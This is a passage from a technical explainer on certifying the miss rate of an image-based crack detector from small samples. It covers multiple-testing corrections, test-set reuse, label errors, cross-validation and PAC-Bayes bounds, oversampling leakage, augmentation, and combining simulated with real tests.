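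The Bonferroni correction works for candidates as it does for groups. With $J$ candidates and an overall failure level of 5%, each gets a level of $0.05/J$, and the bound after no misses becomes

$$U=1-\left(\frac{0.05}{J}\right)^{1/n}.$$

| Candidates tested on the same 60 parts | Bound for a candidate with no misses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 7.4% |
| 20 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 11.9% |
| 1,000 | 15.2% |

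Choosing among 20 candidates loosens the bound exactly as much as losing half the test parts, because $0.05/20=0.05^2$. The count of candidates has to include every version and threshold that anyone tried on the test set, even those later abandoned.

This correction assumes that the list of candidates does not depend on the test results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies cases where it does, such as when a developer sees the score, changes the detector and tests again. One of its arguments is that if the reported results could have taken $N$ forms, they could have led to at most $N$ different next detectors, so a failure level of $0.05/N$ for each keeps the overall failure level at or below $0.05$.

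The bound therefore depends on how much a testing laboratory reveals. Suppose a laboratory keeps the 60 parts secret, allows five attempts, and answers only "fail" until a detector passes. Before each new attempt, the developer learns only that all earlier ones failed, so the five detectors can be treated as if they had been chosen in advance, and a fifth detector with no misses gets a bound of 7.4%. If the laboratory instead reports the number of misses each time, there are 61 possible answers per attempt and nearly 14 million possible histories before the fifth. The guaranteed bound then rises to about 28%. This bound covers the worst case, which can't be ruled out without knowing how the developer used the reported numbers.

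Dwork and colleagues also designed a reusable holdout, a test set that developers can consult only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. Thresholdout compares a model's result on the training data with its result on the test data. If the two are close, it only confirms that they are. If they differ, it returns the test result with random noise added. Developers can use a large test set to check a huge number of results this way. With 60 cracked parts, each part changes the miss rate by 1.7 percentage points, so enough noise to hide the effect of any one part would make it hard to check a limit of a few percent.

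A test set of a given size supports fewer submissions when the reports are more detailed. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) analyses leaderboards that report the best result so far. For a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria may also grow logarithmically, the required size can grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

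### How much harm reuse has done in practice

Researchers have tuned image classifiers on the same public test sets for years, and the results have held up better than this theory might suggest. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) rebuilt the test sets of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

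The newest models lost less accuracy than the older ones. If reuse had caused these drops, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the replication matched new images to old ones. Their correction left about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

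Data from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, separate the effect of reusing a test set from the effect of harder images. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test set during the competition, and Kaggle ranks them at the end on another part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al.) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions. It found little sign of overfitting, and even among the top submissions the effect was usually below one percentage point of accuracy.

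This is good evidence about large test sets, but it applies poorly to a test set with 60 cracked parts. Several of the competitions with large gaps between the two scores had very small test sets. One had a public test set of 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 examples but from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 examples to protect against overfitting through reuse.

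Choosing the candidate with the best test result favors lucky candidates, and luck affects results more in small samples. If 20 detectors all have a true miss rate of 5% and err independently, the lowest miss rate observed among them will typically be about 4.6% on 10,000 cracked parts, but on 60 parts it will be 0% more often than not.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows in theory and experiment that test sets with many classes are harder to overfit. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one when there are two classes, but leaves 999 possibilities with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) also found two-class problems more sensitive to excessive tuning, although it scored them with a different measure.

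Comparing models, as the benchmark studies did, also requires less precision than certifying an error rate. An error of one percentage point rarely matters when deciding which of two models is more accurate, but it can be the difference between a miss rate of 1% and one of 2%.

### Wrong labels

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten widely used test sets and estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. At that rate, about two of the 60 crack images would be mislabeled.

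Suppose a share $\eta$ of the parts labelled "cracked" are in fact sound. When the detector correctly passes one of these, the test counts a miss. If $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate, the expected share of apparent misses is

$$\beta_{\text{measured}}=(1-\eta)\,\beta+\eta\,(1-\alpha).$$

If three of the 60 parts labeled as cracked are actually sound, $\eta$ is 5%. For a detector with a true miss rate of 2% and a false-positive rate of 4%, the measured miss rate is then $0.95\times0.02+0.05\times0.96=6.7\%$, more than three times the true rate. A detector that finds all 57 real cracks and correctly passes the three sound parts appears to have missed three of 60, which gives an upper bound of 12.4% on its miss rate. With the labels corrected, it has no misses in 57 cracks, and the bound is 5.1%.

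This error is conservative because it makes a good detector look worse. The bias can reverse if the sound parts have scratches that both the inspector and the detector label as cracks. Three false alarms then count as cracks found, and the test shows no misses in 60 cracks when only 57 were real. The effect here is small: the upper bound on the miss rate is 4.9% instead of 5.1%.

A larger danger is that the manufacturer may re-examine only the apparent misses. Every label it changes will then improve the detector's score, and an inspector who knows this may dismiss a faint crack as a scratch. Someone who does not know the detector's answers should re-examine all 60 parts.

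### Cracks that nobody found

Any test set of known cracks leaves out the cracks that every inspector missed, as does the reject bin. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar problem in research on diagnosing autism. One study excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so it probably overestimated its model's performance.

If a share $u$ of all cracked parts goes undiscovered, the true miss rate is

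$$\beta=(1-u)\,\beta_{\text{known}}+u\,\beta_{\text{hidden}}.$$

The 60 held-out parts provide evidence only about $\beta_{\text{known}}$. Without evidence about the hidden cracks, we have to assume that the detector misses them all for the bound to be valid. If 10% of cracks are hidden, observing no misses in the 60 parts gives a bound of $0.9\times4.9\%+10\%=14.4\%$. Testing more known cracks could never bring this below 10%.

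Finding out how many cracks are hidden requires cutting open many parts. Suppose inspection finds one cracked part in 1,000. For at most 10% of cracks to be hidden, no more than about one in 9,000 of the parts that passed inspection can be cracked. To show this with 95% confidence, the manufacturer has to cut open about 27,000 of those parts, chosen at random, and find no cracks. This number comes from the rule of three.

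Comparing two inspection methods is cheaper but needs a stronger assumption. Suppose inspectors find 50 cracked parts in a batch, and an X-ray of the whole batch finds 48, including 40 of the inspectors' 50. The X-ray thus found 80% of the cracked parts the inspectors found. If it also found 80% of all the cracked parts, the batch contains 60. The two methods together found 58, so two remain undetected. But if hairline cracks are hard to see by either method, the X-ray found less than 80% of the cracked parts the inspectors missed, and more than two remain undetected.

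## Can the same small dataset both train and certify the classifier?

The manufacturer has 140 crack images, 80 for training and 60 for testing. If it moved some of the test images into the training set, the detector would probably miss fewer cracks, but the smaller test set would give a looser bound on the miss rate.

The best split depends on how quickly the detector improves and on the limit it has to meet. Suppose its true miss rate would be 4% after training on 40 cracks, 2% after 80 and 1% after 110. These rates are invented, but with them we can calculate the chance of getting a 95% certificate from each split:

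| Cracks for training | Cracks for testing | Assumed miss rate | Chance of passing, limit 10% | Chance of passing, limit 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 30 | 1% | 74% | 0% |
| 80 | 60 | 2% | 66% | 30% |
| 40 | 100 | 4% | 63% | 9% |

With a limit of 10%, the better detector more than makes up for the smaller test. With a limit of 5%, 30 test cracks are too few even if the detector misses none of them. The manufacturer could avoid the choice if it could use all 140 images to both train and certify the detector.

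### What cross-validation estimates

The usual way to use every example twice is k-fold cross-validation. With ten folds, and assuming that all 140 images show different parts, it works like this:

1. Divide the cracked parts at random into ten folds of 14, and divide the sound parts in the same way.
2. Set the first fold aside and train a detector from scratch on the other nine, which contain 126 cracks.
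3. Count how many of the 14 cracks in the first fold this detector misses.
4. Do the same for each of the other folds, with a newly trained detector each time.
5. Add up the misses and divide by 140.
6. Train the final detector on all 140 cracks.

Each crack is used to test a detector that did not train on it, but the manufacturer will install none of these ten detectors. The result estimates the average miss rate of detectors trained this way on 126 cracks. *Genomic approaches in the management and treatment of breast cancer* similarly describes the result of leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each fold is a single case, as a nearly unbiased estimate for the process that builds the classifier, not for a specific classifier.

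The final detector has 14 more cracks to learn from than the other ten, so on average it is likely to be at least as good, but a certificate concerns one detector. Suppose a training method produces a perfect detector nine times out of ten, and otherwise a detector that finds no cracks at all. Cross-validation would put the miss rate at about 10%, which is the correct average for the method, but each detector would miss either none of the cracks or all of them. Testing the manufacturer's detector on a handful of fresh cracks would show which kind it was.

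Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) prove in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, the cross-validation estimate contains no information about whether a particular fit turned out better or worse than usual. The true error of a fitted model depends on its coefficients, while the estimate depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the data and the model's predictions. For given inputs, the coefficients and residuals are independent.

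*Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification* (Dougherty and Dalton, 2013) describes an experiment with gene data from 295 breast-cancer patients. The experimenters drew 50 patients, trained a classifier on them, estimated its error by leave-one-out cross-validation, and measured its actual error on the remaining patients. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimated error was almost no help in predicting the actual error.

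### How far off the estimate can be

The exact binomial formula does not apply to the combined results of the ten detectors, even if they miss none of the 140 cracks. It requires independent tests of one fixed classifier, but here there are ten, and any two share 112 of their 126 training cracks, so their errors tend to occur together. Applying the formula anyway to zero misses in 140 cracks would give a bound of 2.1%, less than half the 4.9% from the 60 held-out cracks.

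Bates and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 input variables. Standard 90% intervals from cross-validation missed the true error rate 31% of the time, instead of the intended 10%. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended coverage. Bates and colleagues propose a nested form of cross-validation that estimates the spread better, and it came close to the intended coverage in many of their examples. This is useful for comparing training methods, but it does not provide a guarantee for one detector.

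*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) gives rough error bars for classifiers that are about 75% accurate: ±15 percentage points with 30 cases, ±10 with 100, ±6 with 300 and ±3 with 1,000. At 100 cases, the binomial distribution alone would give ±7. Varoquaux surveyed 642 brain-imaging studies and found a median sample size of 89. In his simulations, the spread between folds, which researchers often use as the margin of error, was at best 0.7 times the correct width.

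Repeating cross-validation with new random folds helps only a little. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) splits the variance of the cross-validation estimate into a part from the sample and a part from the random assignment to folds. More repetitions reduce only the second part, which is already small for k-fold cross-validation. The paper also proves that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, which allows valid intervals for the average performance of the training method, but a normal approximation is hard to trust with 140 cracks and very few misses.

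A perfect cross-validation score on a small dataset can be misleading. *Addressing the Challenge of Defining Valid Proteomic Biomarkers and Classifiers* reports a classifier built from seven patients and seven controls that classified every case correctly in leave-one-out cross-validation. A blinded test on separate data did not confirm this result. With 67 patients and 67 controls, cross-validation and the blinded test gave similar results.

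Dougherty and Dalton also compare guarantees that require no assumptions about the data. For a separate test set of $m$ cases, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimate is at most $1/\sqrt{4m}$, or 3.5 percentage points for 200 cases. For leave-one-out, they cite one of the few known guarantees, which covers a very simple classification rule. Its bound for 200 cases is 50.6 points.

For these reasons, *Cross-validation and bootstrapping are unreliable in a small sample classification* (Isaksson, Wallman and colleagues, 2008) recommends reporting a Bayesian interval from a simple held-out test, or some other conservative measure of uncertainty. Cross-validation is still useful within the training set. The manufacturer can run it on the 80 training cracks to choose a network and to guess the miss rate when planning the final test.

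### Bootstrap and resubstitution

The bootstrap replaces folds with random draws. The manufacturer draws 140 cracks from its 140 with replacement, so some appear several times and about 51 not at all. It trains a detector on the draw, tests it on the cracks left out, and averages the results over many rounds. Each detector trains on only about 89 different cracks, so the error estimate tends to be too high. Some versions correct for this by combining the estimate with the error on the training data.

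Braga-Neto and Dougherty compared cross-validation with the bootstrap in *Is cross-validation valid for small-sample microarray classification?* (2004). In small samples, cross-validation estimates varied too much to be reliable individually. Bootstrap estimates varied less, but took far more computing and were often more biased. In *Estimating misclassification error* (2012), Ounpraseuth, Lensing and colleagues found that ordinary k-fold estimates were slightly too high, while a method that combined the bootstrap with cross-validation gave estimates that were much too low, which is the more dangerous error for a certificate.

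Resubstitution, the simplest method, tests the final classifier on its own training data. This evaluates the right classifier, but the result can be optimistic because a network that has memorised its training cracks will miss none of them. *Generalized Resubstitution for Classification Error Estimation* (Ghane and Braga-Neto, 2021) studies ways to reduce this optimism. Bolstered resubstitution replaces each training case with a small cloud of similar cases around it. If 20% of a crack's cloud falls on the "no crack" side of the decision boundary, it counts as 0.2 of a miss, even if the classifier labels the original correctly. A related method uses the labels of a case's nearest neighbours.

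Ghane and Braga-Neto tested these estimators on synthetic data with 20 to 100 cases and four types of classifier. For three of the four, bolstered estimates were closer to the true error than those from cross-validation or the bootstrap. For the fourth, a nearest-neighbour classifier, the standard clouds still gave error estimates that were too low. They also trained a small image network on 200 to 800 handwritten digits. Bolstering was more accurate than plain resubstitution, and adjusting the size of the clouds nearly removed the remaining bias. To make that adjustment, they retrained the network on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest.

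The bolstered estimate is too low if the clouds are too small and too high if they are too large. It is guaranteed only to approach the true error as the sample grows, and only for certain classifiers. With 80 cracks, it may be a good guess, but it has no confidence level.

### A bound from the training data

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds do have a confidence level, and they allow the same data to train the classifier and bound its error. They apply to a randomized classifier, which is a probability distribution over networks. For each new part, the system draws a network at random from this distribution and returns that network's answer.

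Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, give a standard inequality that goes back to Langford, Seeger and Maurer. Applied to cracked parts alone, it becomes

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat\beta(Q),\beta(Q)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{N}.$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $N$ is the number of cracked parts in the training data. They must be independent draws from the cracked parts met in use.
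- $Q_0$, the prior, is a distribution over networks that the manufacturer chooses without looking at those cracks.
- $Q$, the posterior, is the distribution after training. It may depend on the cracks in any way.
- $\hat\beta(Q)$ is the share of the training cracks that networks drawn from $Q$ miss on average.
- $\beta(Q)$ is their average miss rate on new cracked parts, the unknown quantity.
- $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)$ is the average of $\ln\big(Q(h)/Q_0(h)\big)$ over networks $h$ drawn from $Q$. It is zero if training changes nothing, and grows as $Q$ moves away from $Q_0$.
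- $\mathrm{kl}(q,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ measures how far apart two error rates are.
- $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the inequality fails, here 5%.

The inequality holds for all $Q$ at once, so the manufacturer may choose $Q$ after seeing the data. The KL term loosens the bound to account for this choice.

If the networks miss none of the training cracks, the left side simplifies to $-\ln(1-\beta(Q))$, and

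$$\beta(Q)\le 1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{N}\right).$$

The exact bound from a test set with no misses has the same form, but with only $\ln(1/\delta)\approx3.0$ in the numerator. For 80 training cracks, the logarithm in the PAC-Bayes bound is 5.9 before we add the KL term. For example, if the manufacturer lists $M$ detectors beforehand, gives them equal weight in $Q_0$, and lets the training data pick one, the KL term is $\ln M$.

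| What training does | KL | Bound, 80 cracks | Bound, 140 cracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| Picks one of 2 detectors | 0.7 | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| Picks one of 100 detectors | 4.6 | 12.3% | 7.4% |
| Picks one of a million detectors | 13.8 | 21.8% | 13.3% |
| Moves far from the prior | 100 | 73% | 53% |

With 80 cracks, the bound cannot match the 4.9% from the 60 held-out cracks, even if training changes nothing. With all 140 cracks in training, it can match 4.9% only if the manufacturer uses them just to choose between two detectors. Foong and colleagues prove that no bound from the same general family can be tighter than the one obtained by dropping the $2\sqrt N$ from the logarithm. Nobody has proved that version valid, and even it would match 4.9% only for a choice among at most 54 detectors.

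A better prior reduces the KL term. The manufacturer could start from a network trained on other images, or use some of its own cracks to build the prior. But cracks used for the prior no longer count towards $N$. If 40 of the 80 go into the prior, the lowest possible bound rises to 12.9%, so the manufacturer again has to choose between using cracks to improve the classifier and using them to certify it.

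Foong and colleagues also tested the two approaches on simple synthetic problems with 30 examples each, optimising the training method separately for each kind of bound. The lowest bounds came from training on 12 examples and applying the exact binomial bound to the other 18. However, the resulting classifiers made about twice as many errors as those from the comparable PAC-Bayes method, which could train on all 30.

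A training-set bound also requires the training images to be a random sample. A manufacturer can draw 60 test parts at random from production, but its training images often come from wherever it could find cracks.

### From randomized to frozen classifiers

A randomized classifier may label the same photograph "crack" on one run and "no crack" on another. The bound applies to the average error rate over $Q$, and a single network drawn from $Q$ and then frozen can have a higher error rate. If the average miss rate is 5%, up to half of the networks could have a miss rate of 10% or more.

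*(Not) Bounding the True Error* (Langford and Caruana, 2001), whose title plays on this distinction, gave the first useful bound of this kind for a neural network. Langford and Caruana trained a small network with two hidden nodes on 100 synthetic examples. They measured how much random noise each weight could take before accuracy fell noticeably, and used those noise levels to define $Q$. The resulting bound was non-vacuous (below 100%), while the conventional bound for the original network was two to three orders of magnitude higher. Dziugaite and Roy popularised the approach for modern networks in 2017. Dziugaite and others later acknowledged that a test set would still give tighter bounds, and Langford had found the same on datasets of about 145 examples.

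The bounds have since improved. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports 95% certificates of 8.8% to 9.4% for deep convolutional networks whose error on 10,000 unseen images was 0.8% to 1.0%. This is impressive for a bound from training data, but 100 errors in 10,000 test images give an exact binomial bound of 1.2%. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) derives tighter closed-form versions of the inequality above, but these are simplifications of it, so they can't give lower bounds than the ones in the table.

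Other recent work certifies a fixed network directly, but this again requires fresh data. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) builds its certificate from held-out errors and the agreement between models. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, train a second, simpler model that is easier to certify. The original network can be wrong only where the simple model is wrong or the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the simple model's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Measuring disagreement requires new images, but nobody has to label them.

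Sample compression is one way to certify the simple model. If a model depends on only a few of its training examples, the rest can serve as a test set, with a penalty because the training method chose those few. Suppose a detector depended on only five of the 80 training cracks and missed none of the other 75. The version of the bound that Bazinet and colleagues use would then put the miss rate at no more than 42%.

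### Why a bound on overall error says little about missed cracks

The calculations above used cracked parts alone. Published training-set bounds usually concern the overall error rate $R$, which combines both kinds of error. If $\pi$ is the prevalence of cracks, $\beta$ the miss rate and $\alpha$ the false-positive rate, then

$$R=\pi\beta+(1-\pi)\alpha,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta\le\frac{R}{\pi}.$$

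The 4,000 training images include 80 cracks, or 2%. At that prevalence, a detector that labels every image "no crack" has an overall error rate of only 2%, though it misses every crack. Even a 1% bound on overall error allows a detector to miss half of the cracks. The 8.8% certificate for deep networks would be more than four times the error rate of the detector that always labels images "no crack". A detector can likewise have high cross-validated accuracy and still miss most cracks.

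The disagreement method also requires dividing by $\pi$. Without labels, the manufacturer can measure only how often two models disagree over all parts. If the models disagree on 0.5% of parts, those parts could include a quarter of the cracked ones.

To limit the miss rate to 10% in this way, the manufacturer would need an overall error bound of 0.2%. A test on 1,497 randomly drawn parts could establish that bound if the detector made no errors. About 30 of those parts would be cracked, and testing the miss rate directly takes 29 cracked parts. Testing overall error therefore doesn't reduce the number of cracked parts needed, and a single false alarm on the other 1,467 parts would make the test fail.

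## What do augmented and synthetic data add to the evidence?

A manufacturer that is short of crack images can make more by rotating, blurring or blending the ones it has, or by rendering cracks on a computer. Training on these images may improve the detector, and a later test on 60 fresh real cracks remains valid because the binomial formula does not depend on how the detector was trained. However, the images do not count as additional real cracks if they are used in the test set. A simulator can reduce the number of real tests needed for some measurements, but only if its results closely track the real ones, and checking that requires real cases.

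### More positives for training

Augmentation means making extra examples by altering real ones. Rotating a photograph of a crack adds something the engineer knows, namely that a crack is still a crack whichever way the part lies. Oversampling only raises the share of positives in the training data. Its simplest form copies the existing positives at random. SMOTE, the method of Chawla and colleagues, creates new points between them:

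1. Pick a positive example $x$, written as a list of numerical features.
2. Find its nearest positive neighbours, often five, and pick one of them, $x'$, at random.
3. Draw a number $\lambda$ at random between 0 and 1.
4. Add the point $x+\lambda(x'-x)$ to the training data and label it positive.

Blending two photographs of cracks would produce an image with two faint cracks, so for image data it makes more sense to interpolate features extracted by a network than raw pixels.

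Class weighting multiplies the penalty for errors on positives during training, but it adds no data. The manufacturer's 4,000 training images show 3,920 sound parts and 80 cracked ones, so a weight of 49 on the cracked images gives both classes equal total weight. Including every crack image 49 times has the same effect on the total penalty.

Balancing the classes also distorts the probabilities that the model predicts. If $\pi$ is the share of cracks in the training data, the odds of a crack in image $x$ are

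$$\frac{\Pr(\text{crack}\mid x)}{\Pr(\text{no crack}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid\text{crack})}{p(x\mid\text{no crack})}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The last factor is 1/49 in the original data and 1 after balancing, so a model that fits the balanced data perfectly gives odds that are 49 times too high. A 2% probability of a crack becomes 50%, and a 10% probability becomes 84%. The ranking of the images does not change, so a threshold of 50% on the balanced model flags the same images as a threshold of 2% on a model that fits the original data perfectly. In this ideal case, balancing has no benefit beyond that of lowering the threshold.

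Experiments mostly agree with this calculation, even though real models do not fit perfectly. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes a study by Goorbergh and colleagues in which logistic regression models trained with SMOTE, random oversampling or random undersampling (discarding negatives) all strongly overestimated the probability of the rarer class. None ranked cases better than an uncorrected model, and moving the threshold improved the balance between the two kinds of error just as much. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) re-examined published clinical prediction tasks and found that resampling did not improve the AUROC for most of them and often made the probabilities less accurate.

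Researchers agree less on whether developers can repair the probabilities afterwards. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) recommends recalibrating tree-based models after resampling, which means adjusting their probabilities to match observed frequencies. The review cites simulations in which this did not always work. Distorted probabilities do not invalidate a certificate for the miss rate, because the miss rate depends only on which images the frozen detector flags. They matter when someone uses the predicted probability to set the threshold, or reads a score of 84% as an 84% chance of a crack.

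The benefit of tuning a model's threshold varies widely between datasets. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) measured this benefit with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. On a popular credit-card fraud dataset, tuning lowered the F1 of a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, by 0.002. Over 45 tasks, however, random forests gained 0.101 on average, more than any other type of model. Most of the evidence on resampling also comes from tables of numbers rather than photographs, so the manufacturer should compare the options on its own training data.

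Interpolation has a further limit when the tolerable miss rate is very low. Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) point out in *Extreme Binary Classification* that SMOTE and class weighting stay within the convex hull of the observed positives and provide no safety margin beyond it. If all 80 training cracks are wider than a tenth of a millimetre, interpolating between them cannot produce a narrower one.

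### A certificate for synthetic points

One recent oversampling method comes with certificates, but they do not concern error rates. Yadav and Vijay (2026), in *Certified Interpolation Oversampling*, guarantee that a synthetic positive keeps a minimum distance from every negative in the training data. Their method picks a real positive as an anchor and places a new point between two of the anchor's nearest positive neighbours. Let $c$ be the distance from the anchor to the nearest negative, and $r$ the distance to the farthest of the positive neighbours considered. The new point lies within $r$ of the anchor, so by the triangle inequality its distance from any negative is at least

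$$\gamma=c-r.$$

If $c=5$ and $r=3$, for example, no negative can be closer than 2. If $\gamma$ is zero or less, there is no guarantee, and this was usually the case in the 37 main datasets. In the median dataset, only 4.2% of positives had a positive $\gamma$, and in 13 datasets none did.

Yadav and Vijay predicted before their evaluation that their method would gain most over SMOTE on datasets where few positives could be certified, but they found no significant correlation for any of four types of classifier. The method performed about as well as SMOTE on a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds, and none of the oversampling methods they tested consistently beat class weighting or plain copying. Their explanation is that a point far from the negatives is safe but uninformative, because a classifier learns most from cases near the boundary between the classes.

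The synthetic points also differed from real ones. When Yadav and Vijay trained a classifier to distinguish them from real positives held out from the method, it reached an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. A test set of such points would contain too few borderline cases, the cases a detector is most likely to miss.

### Oversampling before the split

Oversampling has to come after the data split, as Kapoor and Narayanan's work on leakage also showed. Suppose the manufacturer puts 20 copies of each of its 140 crack images into one pool and moves a random 30% of the pool, 840 images, into the test set. The chance that a given test image has no copy in the training set is $0.3^{19}$, or about one in ten billion. A detector that had memorised its training images and could find no other crack would miss none of the 840. The exact formula would then give an upper bound of 0.36% on its miss rate,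 when its true miss rate on new cracks is 100%.

SMOTE causes a subtler version of the same leak. Because $\lambda$ is uniform, on average one synthetic point in five lies in the first or last tenth of the line between a real crack and its neighbour. If the manufacturer interpolates before splitting the data, some training points will be near-copies of test cracks, even if it later removes every synthetic point from the test set. Each round of cross-validation must therefore repeat the oversampling using only the training folds.

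### Altered copies in the test set

Suppose the split is clean, but the manufacturer makes nine altered copies of each of its 60 test images, by darkening, blurring or rotating them, for example. The detector finds the crack in all 600 images. Treating these as 600 independent cases would give a bound of 0.5%, but the data support no bound tighter than 4.9%, because there are still 60 cracked parts.

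A detector with a true miss rate of 1% finds the cracks in 60 random parts 55% of the time. If it also finds them in the copies, the bound of 0.5% will be false in more than half of such tests, instead of at most 5%. If the results on two versions of the same part have a correlation of 0.9, the design effect reduces 600 images to the equivalent of about 66 independent ones. Even that figure assumes that the alterations occur in use as often as in the test set.

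Altered copies show how sensitive the detector is to the chosen alterations. If it finds all 60 cracks in the original photographs but only 48 in copies darkened by 30%, dim lighting is a risk, and the manufacturer should control the lighting or retrain the detector.

Augmented images can also support a broader claim with the same bound. If the detector finds the crack in every version of all 60 parts, counting by part gives a bound of 4.9% that covers all ten versions at once, without a Bonferroni correction. The claim applies only to images that software has altered in these particular ways. Checking whether a photograph darkened by software resembles one taken in a dim factory requires photographs from dim factories.

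### Simulated cracks and the gap to real ones

A simulator can produce cracks that the manufacturer has never photographed, each with a known true class. Suppose the detector misses 1,000 of 100,000 rendered cracks. The 95% bound on its miss rate for rendered cracks, $\beta_{\text{sim}}$, is 1.05%. For real cracks,

$$\beta=\beta_{\text{sim}}+\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the real and simulated miss rates. This equation is true by definition, and more rendering makes only its first term more precise. If the renderer draws cracks with more contrast than real ones have, $\Delta$ is positive, and nothing in the 100,000 images would reveal it.

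To measure the gap, the manufacturer needs pairs, each consisting of a real cracked part and a simulated twin with the same alloy, crack and camera position. Let $a$ be the probability that the detector misses the real crack but finds the simulated one, and $b$ the probability of the reverse. Cases where it misses both or finds both cancel out, so

$$\Delta=a-b\le a.$$

If the detector finds the cracks in all 60 real parts, the 95% bound on $a$ is 4.9%. Adding 1.05% for the simulated miss rate gives nearly 6%, which is worse than the 4.9% bound that the same 60 parts give without simulation. Combining two 95% bounds also lowers overall confidence.

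If the detector finds all 60 real cracks and every simulated one, no method can justify a 95% upper bound below 4.9% on its miss rate for real cracks, unless the manufacturer assumes a limit on the difference between the real and simulated miss rates. The certificate would then have to list that assumption. Suppose a method gave a bound of 4% for this result. A detector that misses 4.5% of real cracks but no simulated ones would produce the same result with probability $0.955^{60}\approx6.3\%$, so the bound would be false more often than the 5% allowed. The same argument rules out every other bound below 4.9%.

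### Combining many simulated cases with a few real ones

Simulation can help more when the real tests include some failures, or when they measure a quantity that varies from case to case. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the detector misses real crack $i$ and 0 otherwise, let $S_i$ be the same for its simulated twin, and let $S'_j$ be the results for $k$ further simulated cracks. With $n$ pairs and a weight $w$, the combined estimate is

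$$\hat\beta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-wS_i\big)+\frac{w}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}S'_j.$$

For example, suppose the detector misses 3 of 60 real cracks (5.0%), 2 of their 60 twins (3.3%) and 4.0% of 10,000 further simulated cracks. With $w=1$ the estimate is $5.0\%-3.3\%+4.0\%=5.7\%$. The twins were easier to detect than the average simulated crack, so the 60 real cracks were probably a little easier than average too. The estimate corrects for this.

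Statisticians call this technique control variates. Prediction-powered inference uses the same formula, usually with a model's predictions in place of simulated results. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the predictions are biased. A poor simulator therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

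The gain depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the real and simulated results within a pair. The variance of the estimate is $\operatorname{Var}(Y-wS)/n+w^2\operatorname{Var}(S)/k$. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, choose the weight that minimises it, which gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right).$$

For 60 pairs and 10,000 further simulated cracks, the formula gives:

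| Correlation $\rho$ | Variance compared with 60 real parts alone | Number of real parts with the same variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 66 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 80 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 117 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 308 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the matching rule of thumb that predictions reduce the required number of labelled cases by a fraction of about $\rho^2$. The paper reports that results departed noticeably from its formulas with fewer than 20 labelled cases.

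Luo and colleagues report that adding simulations to real tests greatly improved precision in one case and barely improved it in another. They estimated how close a self-driving car came to other vehicles at intersections, using 138 real drives with simulated twins and 781 further simulations. Real and simulated results had a correlation above 0.9, and without simulation the same precision would have required 807 real drives. For a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3%. They then used 50 of the robot's 200 pairs of real and simulated results to learn a better mapping from simulated to real results. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but reduced the variance by only about 6%, partly because those 50 pairs could no longer contribute to the estimate.

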